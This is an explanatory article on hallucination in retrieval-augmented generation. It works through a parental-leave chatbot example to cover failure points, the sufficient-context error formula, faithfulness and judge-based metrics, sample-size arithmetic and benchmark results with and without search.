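# Reducing hallucination in retrieval-augmented language model applications

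## What is a hallucination in a retrieval-augmented application, and where do errors enter?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building applications on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives the model the question and the passages, and the model writes an answer from them. Companies use RAG for material that the model never saw in training or that has changed since, such as internal policies, product manuals or recent medical guidance. RAG also lets readers check an answer against its source.

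The name comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined a "parametric memory", the knowledge stored in a model's numerical weights during training, with a "non-parametric memory", in their case an index of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of at most 100 words. They trained the search component and the text generator together. Most later applications skip the joint training and put the retrieved passages into the prompt, the text the model receives as input.

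A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Retrieval made the 2020 system more accurate, but the system still made mistakes. Human raters compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of them and less factual in 7.1%. When no retrieved document contained the answer to a question, the generator answered from its weights and was right only 11.8% of the time.

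### One question, from document to answer

Suppose an employee with ten months' service asks a company chatbot how many weeks of paid parental leave she can take. Elastic, a search-software company, has a tutorial on building a chatbot that answers questions about an employer's policies.

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides the pipeline into indexing and querying. Most of the work happens during indexing, before she asks her question. The application splits the staff handbook into chunks, each stored and retrieved as a single unit. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A database stores the chunks and their embeddings.

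At query time, an LLM may first rewrite the question, so that a follow-up like "and for my partner?" makes sense on its own. The application then embeds the question and looks for the nearest chunks. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) gives the score of a chunk d for a question x as the dot product φq(x)·φd(d), where φq and φd are the networks that embed questions and documents. Other systems match words, or combine the two methods. The application keeps the k best chunks, known as the "top-k". A reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each chunk, may reorder them, and a consolidation step may trim them to fit the LLM's input limit.

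Then the application assembles the prompt. By the account in Elastic's *LLM Prompt*, it must contain the user's question, the retrieved passages and an instruction that the answer should come from those passages. The default template in AWS's *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, adds permission to give up when the passages lack the answer, and a warning not to take the user's assertions on trust. A prompt on that pattern for the leave question might look like this:

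```
You answer employees' questions about company policy. Use only the
numbered passages below. If they do not contain the answer, reply that
you could not find it. Check anything the employee asserts against the
passages before relying on it.
```

[1] Leave Policy 2026, section 4.2
Employees with at least six months of service may take 16 weeks of
paid parental leave.

[2] Leave Policy 2026, section 4.6
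Employees must give eight weeks' notice before parental leave begins.

[3] Leave Policy 2026, section 7.1
Employees may carry over up to five days of unused annual leave.

Question: I joined ten months ago. How many weeks of paid parental
leave can I take?
```

The model receives this text and nothing else from the handbook. "Use only the numbered passages below" is a grounding instruction. The next sentence invites abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying that the evidence is missing. Passage 3 is useless here; the search returned it because it is also about leave. The right answer is 16 weeks.

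### True and supported are different things

The chatbot's answer can go wrong in two independent ways. It can contain a factual error, which is a statement that is false whatever the retrieved passages contain. It can also make claims that the passages don't support. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the passages do support. A claim can therefore be true and supported, true but unsupported, false but supported, or false and unsupported.

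| Answer | What happened | True? | Do the passages support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 weeks." | The model read passage 1 correctly | Yes | Yes |
| "16 weeks, and you can split them into two blocks." | The splitting rule exists, in a section that the search missed | Yes | Only the first claim |
| "12 weeks." | The search returned the 2023 policy in place of the 2026 one | No | Yes |
| "20 weeks." | No passage contains this figure | No | No |

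*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction formally for tests that compare a model's answer with a reference answer R. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that R does not support. It fails on factual correctness if it contains a claim that R contradicts, or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. A correct answer with a true extra detail, like the one about splitting the leave into blocks, therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. The formulas need one change for RAG. If R stands for the retrieved passages, contradicting R no longer proves that a claim is wrong, because a passage from 2023 can contradict a true claim about 2026.

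Researchers have never agreed on which of these failures count as "hallucination". *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on automatic summarization, where it meant content unfaithful to the document being summarized. Writers on LLMs later broadened it to include false facts and faulty logic. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for narrowing it again to inconsistency with the model's input or training data, and for classing errors about the world under "factuality". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes and takes the overlap as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. The broad sense covers every row of the table except the plain "16 weeks". That is convenient for a builder who wants to prevent all of these errors, but it obscures that they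 need different remedies. A grounding instruction targets unsupported claims, so it cannot help with the "12 weeks" error, which the model copied faithfully from a document that should not have been there.

It may even make that case worse. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed, with dated official sources for both the old and new answers. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers by GPT-5.5. With the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, outdated documents overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers when the prompt merely included the document, and 66% and 75% when it also told the model to follow the document. Putting dates in the prompt helped only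 a little. Explicitly stating when the old rule stopped applying helped a great deal, and the larger Qwen model then switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases.

In the experiments of *HoH* (2025), a benchmark built around outdated information, outdated passages did more harm than having no relevant passage. A perfect faithfulness score is therefore reassuring only if someone keeps the document collection current.

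### Where errors enter

The usual starting point is the list of seven failure points that Barnett and colleagues published in January 2024. They drew it from three systems: one that helps researchers review papers, a tutor for university students, and a biomedical question-answering system that they asked 1,000 questions. The examples below are from the leave chatbot.

1. **Missing content.** No document answers the question. The handbook has no rule for foster parents, say, and the model answers anyway.
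2. **Missed the top-ranked documents.** The right chunk exists but ranks below the top k.
3. **Not in context.** The search finds the chunk, and the consolidation step drops it before the model sees it.
4. **Not extracted.** The chunk is in the prompt but the model fails to pull out the answer, typically because of noise or contradictory passages.
5. **Wrong format.** The employee asks for a table and gets a paragraph.
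6. **Incorrect specificity.** "Leave depends on length of service" is true and no use to her.
7. **Incomplete.** She asks for the length of leave and the conditions, and the answer omits the notice period although passage 2 contains it.

The list covers more than hallucination, because wrong format, poor specificity and incompleteness make an answer less useful without necessarily making it false. It also covers little of what happens when the application splits the documents into chunks.

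Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, filled that gap with 16 error types, sorted by the stage that causes them: chunking, retrieval, reranking or generation. In one example, a chunking error made retrieval fail. Asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, their system missed the chunk with the answer, which explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form. The country's name was in a different chunk, so the search scored this one as barely relevant. A handbook chunk that begins "Such employees may take 16 weeks" could be missed for the same reason.

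Leung and colleagues ran their pipeline on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and used a classifier to sort the 832 wrong answers by the stage where the error arose. It assigned 239 to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. These counts are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 57.8% of the time and was biased toward generation. The annotators traced 77 of 377 confirmed errors to chunking, 161 to retrieval, 46 to reranking and 93 to generation, so about three-quarters arose before generation.

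Only 34 of the 832 errors were classed as "fabricated content", and Leung and colleagues conclude that hallucination is relatively rare in RAG. That holds for the narrow sense of the word, but many of their other categories also describe false statements presented as fact. In 178 answers, the model misinterpreted a passage it had been given, and a system that misses a chunk often answers anyway. Their taxonomy deliberately excludes faults in the document collection, and the 2024 list has no entry for them either, so neither covers the outdated policy. This omission matters for any application whose documents change every year.

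### Sufficient context and the error rate

The answer "20 weeks" is a different kind of failure depending on whether the prompt contains passage 1 or only the notice rule. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by defining retrieved context as sufficient if and only if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) puts the test more plainly, as whether a diligent reader could answer from the context alone. The notice rule is relevant to parental leave, but no reader could work out the length of leave from it.

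Joren and colleagues give the example of the question of which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also states that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an application can run it on live questions. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. However, a context can be sufficient but wrong, as when the 2023 leave policy is retrieved alone and supports the answer "12 weeks".

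The definition splits the error rate into parts. Let s be the chance that the context is sufficient, h1 the rate of wrong answers when it is, and h0 the rate of wrong answers when it is not. The overall rate of wrong answers, e, is then

**e = s·h1 + (1 − s)·h0**

If an application retrieves sufficient context for 80% of questions, answers 5% of those wrongly, and gives a wrong answer to half of the rest, then e = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. The application answers 14 of every 100 questions wrongly, and 10 of those 14 are questions for which it did not retrieve sufficient context.

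If we change one number at a time in this example, halving h0 lowers e the most, to 0.09. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it to 0.095, and halving h1 lowers it to 0.12. The ranking varies by application. When s is close to 1, e depends almost entirely on h1. Better retrieval helps more when the gap between h0 and h1 is larger, because moving a question from insufficient to sufficient context lowers its rate only from h0 to h1.

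In practice, h1 is above zero and h0 is below one. The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested made mistakes even with sufficient context, and were right 35–62% of the time without it, partly because of what they had learned in training and partly because they guessed correctly. A model can also abstain, which counts as neither right nor wrong. An application that refused every question would have an e of zero but would be useless, so e should be reported with the abstention rate.

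The split into two cases is a simplification, because the documents may cover only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, where the model should answer the covered part and decline the rest. If the employee asks how long her leave is and whether she can split it, the prompt above is sufficient for only half of her question. The three numbers are also not independent. Passing more chunks to the model raises s, but the added noise can raise h1 as well.

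Even so, the formula shows roughly what each tool is for. Chunking, search and reranking act mainly on s. When Leung and colleagues made their chunks follow sentence boundaries and passed more of them to the model, errors from the stages before generation fell from 560 to 246, while generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288.

The wording of the prompt affects h1 and h0 because it can restrict the model to the passages and allow it to abstain. Few-shot examples, which are worked questions and answers in the prompt, also affect both. One might show the chatbot declining a question that the handbook does not cover. Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For example, the model might write that an employee has ten months' service and the threshold is six, so she qualifies. Chain-of-thought should matter most for h1, when the answer depends on combining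 several facts.

Agents can change all three numbers. In agentic RAG, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop, so it can raise s by trying again after a poor result. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, describes a pattern in which a second agent checks whether a draft answer is grounded in the retrieved material. If that check catches unsupported claims before the employee reads them, it lowers both h1 and h0.

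## How is the error rate measured, and how far can the number be trusted?

Calculating e requires sorting the answers into right, wrong and declined. A person can sort a few dozen by reading them, but for thousands, builders use software, usually a trained classifier or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers). These tools don't all count the same things as errors, so the same batch of answers can have an error rate of 5% by one count and 20% by another.

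### Checking an answer claim by claim

RAGAS, an open-source evaluation toolkit that dates from 2023, made the claim-by-claim approach popular. Its faithfulness measure has two steps. A judge model first rewrites the answer as a list of short statements that make sense on their own. It then compares each statement with the retrieved passages and decides whether the statement follows from them. If S is the set of statements and V is the set that the judge accepts, the score is

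**F = |V| / |S|**

Suppose the leave chatbot has the same three handbook passages as before and replies: "With more than six months' service, you can take 16 weeks of paid parental leave. You must give eight weeks' notice, and you can split the leave into two blocks." The judge might break this into four claims:

1. Paid parental leave requires at least six months' service. Passage 1 supports this.
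2. The employee can take 16 weeks. Passage 1 supports this.
3. She must give eight weeks' notice. Passage 2 supports this.
4. She can split the leave into two blocks. No passage supports this.

So F = 3/4 = 0.75. If the judge had merged the first two claims into one, the same answer would have scored 2/3. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge with the same instructions.

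The measure is also undefined for abstentions. "I could not find it" makes no claim about leave, so its score is 0/0, and the evaluator has to decide whether to skip the answer or give it a fixed score. An answer can also be perfectly faithful but useless. "You must give eight weeks' notice" scores 1.0 even when the question was about the length of leave.

### Scoring the whole answer

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, uses a classifier called HHEM to compare a text with the source it was written from. HHEM gives the text a single score between 0 and 1, and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The score doesn't show which claims are unsupported, so a builder who sees a 0.3 still has to find them.

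Answer-level correctness ignores the passages and compares the answer with a reference answer, here "16 weeks". The crudest method, exact match, accepts only the reference wording, so "sixteen weeks" might fail. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) tested this on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by putting correct answers into other valid forms. The exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The 95% interval for that fall is very wide, from 36 to 92 points, but even 36 points would far exceed the difference between most pairs of RAG configurations. A judge model that checks for equivalent meaning avoids much of this problem but introduces other errors.

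Here is how three replies to the leave question come out under the different measures, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes:

| Reply | Faithfulness | Any unsupported claim? | Agrees with the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-claim answer | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| "12 weeks", copied from the 2023 policy | 1.0 | No | No |
| "I could not find it" | Undefined | No | No, but not a false statement either |

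The gap between claim-level and answer-level rates is mostly arithmetic. Take 100 answers of four claims each, with 20 unsupported claims among the 400. The claim-level error rate is 5%. If those 20 claims fall in 20 different answers, 20% of the answers contain an error. If they all fall in the same five answers, only 5% do. When each of m claims has an independent chance q of being unsupported, the share of answers with at least one is

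**1 − (1 − q)^m**

If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 19% of four-claim answers and 40% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one error. A chatbot that starts writing longer answers will therefore have a higher answer-level error rate even if each claim is as reliable as before. Shortening the answers lowers the rate, but may do so by removing information the employee needed.

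### What Vectara's board tests

For its leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarize articles using only what each article contains, in no more than a fifth of its length. HHEM scores each summary, and the hallucination rate is the percentage that score below 0.5. Vectara excludes articles that a model declines to summarize, so it also publishes each model's answer rate. The dataset introduced in late 2025 has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About half are simple texts such as news stories, and half are dense ones such as a chip's reference manual.

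The model is always given the article, so no search takes place. The article normally contains everything the summary needs, so in the error formula s is close to 1 and the board measures something like h1, with unsupported summaries in place of wrong answers. That is useful to know about a model, but it leaves out every error that starts in retrieval.

When the new dataset launched, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new and much stronger at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are no guide to which model to choose today.

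Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It ends its announcement of the board by offering HHEM and a separate hallucination corrector to anyone who needs fewer hallucinations, and high rates for famous models are good advertising for both. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't repeat the whole test because Vectara picked the articles, keeps them private and supplies the judge.

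### What AA-Omniscience tests

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests models without giving them passages or a search tool. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built the first version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, from 6,000 short-answer questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

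A grading model then sorts the answers into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstained. Three scores come out of these counts:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right, and a partial answer or a response such as "I don't know" to the others.

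The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 private questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods. It leaves out questions that had become too easy. That change alone lowers most models' scores, so 2025 scores can't be compared with 2026 scores.

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* board, with 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy, with 68%, and third on net score, with 46. The net score is correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, so Fable 5.1 gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions it didn't get right, or 69%. For Carbon, solving c − i = 54 and i = 0.11 × (100 − c), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of wrong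 ones, gives about 59 correct and 5 wrong.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Which of these is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. On these figures, Fable 5.1 would be better only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about 0.54 times the benefit of a right one. That might be true of a brainstorming tool, but it is unlikely for a chatbot that tells employees how much leave they can book.

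The hallucination rate is a poor score to use alone because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. If its successor gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it made no more errors and answered more questions. The net score has the opposite weakness, because it can rank a model highly for abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

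### One model, two very different ranks

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the choice of score matters. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked it second on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. It was also second on AA-Omniscience accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. Yet its hallucination rate was 59%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the board at the start of that month, at 4%. Argon had scored 50 on the Intelligence Index in October, when the leader had 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Avoiding hallucinations makes up 5% of that index, so choosing a model by its overall rank barely takes hallucination into account.

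Models also rank differently on different companies' leaderboards. In late 2025 Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 39%, and Jackson and colleagues placed it among the models that combined more knowledge with relatively good reliability. On Vectara's leaderboard, its hallucination rate was more than three times that of the top-ranked model. AA-Omniscience tests recall of obscure facts, while Vectara's leaderboard tests whether a model can summarize an article without adding to it, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking on both.

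Google's FACTS suite has separate tests for answering from memory, answering with a search tool, answering questions about images, and writing a long answer based on a supplied document. The overall score averages these tests. The document test is the closest match for an application that retrieves text, followed by the search test, but a model can have a high average without doing well on either.

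For RAG, AA-Omniscience is mainly useful as a hint about h0, the rate of wrong answers when the context is insufficient. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge that tends to recognize its limits may suit applications with tools. Their example was Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. The reasoning is sensible, since the documents can supply the knowledge. But the benchmark gives only a hint, because a model may be more likely to guess when its prompt contains the notice rule and two other passages about leave than when it contains no passages.

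### When the judge is wrong

Any automatic score mixes the chatbot's errors with the judge's. Let p be the true share of bad answers, d the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

**m = p·d + (1 − p)·f**

If 10% of answers are bad, a judge that flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones gives a measured error rate of 8% + 9% = 17%. If the builder then halves the true rate to 5%, the measured rate falls to 4% + 9.5% = 13.5%, a drop of only about a fifth. More test questions would not help, because the bias is the same in every batch.

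Solving the equation for the true rate gives p = (m − f) / (d − f). In the second case, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. Estimating d and f requires a hand-labelled sample of answers, ideally from each configuration. If the judge flags long answers more readily, d and f will differ between a chatbot that writes long answers and one that writes short ones, and using the same estimates for both will make the correction wrong for at least one of them.

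Vectara's 2024 announcement of *HHEM 2.1* reported that the classifier detected hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but both of those models are now very old. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers later cited the limitations of existing detectors as their reason for building FaithJudge, a judge model that uses a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. They report that these examples substantially improve its judgments.

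Jackson and colleagues chose their grader by comparing several models with manual grading. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human graders, ahead of GPT-5, which suggests that the strongest available model is not necessarily the best judge. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges for a test of legal work. A panel helps only when its members make different mistakes.

### How many questions are enough?

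Even a perfect judge leaves sampling error, because the test questions are only a sample of what employees will ask. For an error rate p measured on n independent questions, the 95% interval is roughly

**p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

With p = 10% and n = 100, the square root is 0.03 and the margin is about 6 points. If a builder finds ten errors in 100 answers, the true rate is probably between 4% and 16%. A chatbot with a true error rate of 3% would answer 100 questions without a mistake about one time in twenty, so finding no errors does not prove that the rate is zero.

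Comparing two configurations takes far more questions. Suppose the present prompt gives 10% errors and a new one truly gives 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, using separate questions for each, the number needed per configuration is

**n ≈ 7.85 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93] / 0.03² ≈ 1,350**

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. So the builder needs 2,700 questions in total to confirm an improvement that removes almost a third of the errors. Many teams have a test set of one or two hundred questions, which is only enough to detect very large effects.

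Giving both configurations the same questions is much more efficient. Some questions are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither sort helps to tell the two apart. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. Say the new prompt fixes 5% of the questions and breaks 2%, for the same net gain of 3 points. The disagreement rate D is 7%, and the formula becomes

**n ≈ 7.85 × (D − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600**

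The builder now needs about 600 questions in all, each answered by both configurations. The number is lower only because the two configurations tend to get the same questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, D would be nearly 16% and n would again be about 1,350.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Forty questions about one leave policy are not independent, because one badly split chunk could cause errors in most of the answers. The four claims in one answer are not independent either, so 100 answers with 400 claims provide less information than 400 separate answers would.

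The same arithmetic applies to public leaderboards. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, but a model's hallucination rate is calculated only from the ones it doesn't get right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is about 68%, its hallucination rate of 59% is based on about 960 questions and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, and a gap that small is weak evidence that the two models' rates differ.

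### Would the same test give the same result tomorrow?

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a score can change between runs. Jackson and colleagues repeated their benchmark ten times for a sample of models and found a standard deviation in the net score below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to half a point out of 100, because changing one answer among 6,000 moves the 100-point score by 0.017. This variation is small enough to justify running the full test once. With 100 questions instead of 6,000, it would be roughly eight times as large.

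Small test sets need repeated runs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) raised the number of runs per question on a long-document test from 10 to 25, and the average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The added runs alone should have brought it to about ±3.0, since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The update also corrected two answer keys and replaced the grader, which may account for the extra narrowing. Repeated runs average out the model's variability, but they can't make a narrow set of questions representative.

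The same index compares companies that host identical open-weight models. Of 103 hosted versions, 24 scored statistically below a copy that Artificial Analysis ran itself. Hosts compress the model's weights, limit the length of its output and sometimes introduce bugs. A builder who tests a model with one host and deploys it with another has unintentionally changed the configuration.

An average error rate can also stay stable while individual answers change from one attempt to the next. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the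 gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four tries in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. But a company chatbot has to answer the same question repeatedly, as when hundreds of employees ask about parental leave, each in their own words. A single-try score of 97% can mean that a few of them get a different policy from everyone else.

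The exact figures won't carry over to RAG because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But a team testing a RAG chatbot can use the same method, writing each test question in several ways, running each version more than once, and counting how many questions the chatbot gets right every time. For the sample-size calculation, 100 questions in four wordings are much closer to 100 questions than to 400.

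## How much error does retrieval remove, and what remains?

The simplest way to measure the effect of retrieval is to ask a model the same questions with and without a search tool. On easy material, search removes most of the errors. In 2025, OpenAI ran this comparison with GPT-5 Thinking on FActScore, a test that checks each fact in the biographies a model writes. Without search, 3.7% of the model's claims were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With search, 1.0% were wrong, according to the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, so search cut the error rate by nearly three-quarters.

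Models with search make even fewer errors on short questions that have one undisputed answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 Thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of such questions. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so there is almost no room left to improve.

Models that can search the web still make factual errors in real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers real ChatGPT conversations in which the model could search. GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, an older reasoning model, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Both models could browse, so web access doesn't explain why GPT-5 Thinking's rate of false claims was about a third of o3's.

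### HalluHard: difficult questions, with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because existing tests had become too easy for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, which are unlikely to be discussed often in a model's training data. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

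The judge then breaks each answer into claims and looks for the cited sources on the web, in up to five rounds of searching. Most automatic fact-checkers read only the snippets that a search engine displays. This one opens the source itself, including PDFs, picks out the most relevant 1,500 words or so, and makes two decisions:

1. Does the cited source exist, with the details given?
2. Does its content support the claim?

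A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real, but the questions have answers that do not change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks them for packages, imports and functions that don't exist, and marks the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the questions in each of the other three domains and sampled five claims per response, up to 1,500 claims per domain. They ran all 200 programming conversations.

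These are the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that they tested both ways:

| Domain | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
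| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both models now have successors, so the size of the drop matters more here than the rates themselves. The averages are rough because they mix percentages of claims with a percentage of whole responses.

Search helped most on research papers and medical guidelines, where the models did worst from memory. It had no detectable effect for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases or for Opus 4.5 on programming. Hallucination rates rose slightly in both cases, but chance could explain the increases, since the margin of error on the difference is at least 3 percentage points for the legal claims and 5 for the programming responses. Search may have added little on legal cases because many of the questions come from bar exams, which mostly require applying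 a standard rule to a set of facts.

Without search, Opus 4.5 had to cite papers from memory, and the benchmark counts a true statement attributed to the wrong paper as a hallucination. The model's 60% rate therefore does not mean that 60% of what it wrote was false. The benchmark measures something close to faithfulness, but it checks statements against the papers the model cited instead of retrieved passages.

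### Missing sources and unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often claims failed each of the two checks. Search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference, meaning a source that didn't exist or had the wrong details, from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. These are drops of around four-fifths, as expected, since a model that has just found a page can copy its title and address.

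It is much less reliable at making the source and the claim agree. Subtracting the bad references from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. Out of every 100 claims:

| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
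| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement came from better references. The share of its claims that cited a real source but weren't supported by it went from 47.2% to 46.2%, effectively no change given the sample size. Opus 4.5's share fell by half, but was still more than a fifth. These errors are also harder for readers to catch than citations of nonexistent papers, because checking them means reading the source instead of just searching for its title.

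Part of the difference between the two models may come from the types of sources they used. GPT-5.2 Thinking retrieved research papers more often, and Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model that cites a paper after seeing only its abstract is likely to guess at the details. Builders who control their own document collection can avoid this problem by giving the model the full text of the relevant passage.

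To test the judge's accuracy, two postgraduates spent about ten hours each checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time on that question and 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right. If every disagreement about content were a false alarm, a measured rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 18%, and if every one were a missed error, the true rate would be about 42%. The exact levels are therefore uncertain, but a judge with this error rate couldn't by itself produce Opus 4.5's 54-point drop on research questions.

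### Longer conversations and more thinking

Hallucination rates rose in later turns in the three domains that required citations. The likely cause is that the model reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier mistakes, and treats them as established. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. In programming, rates fell in later turns. Those conversations tend to start with "build X" and narrow to "fix this function", which leaves less to invent. A company chatbot faces the risk of rising hallucination whenever an employee asks a follow-up question, and a test set of only opening questions won't detect it.

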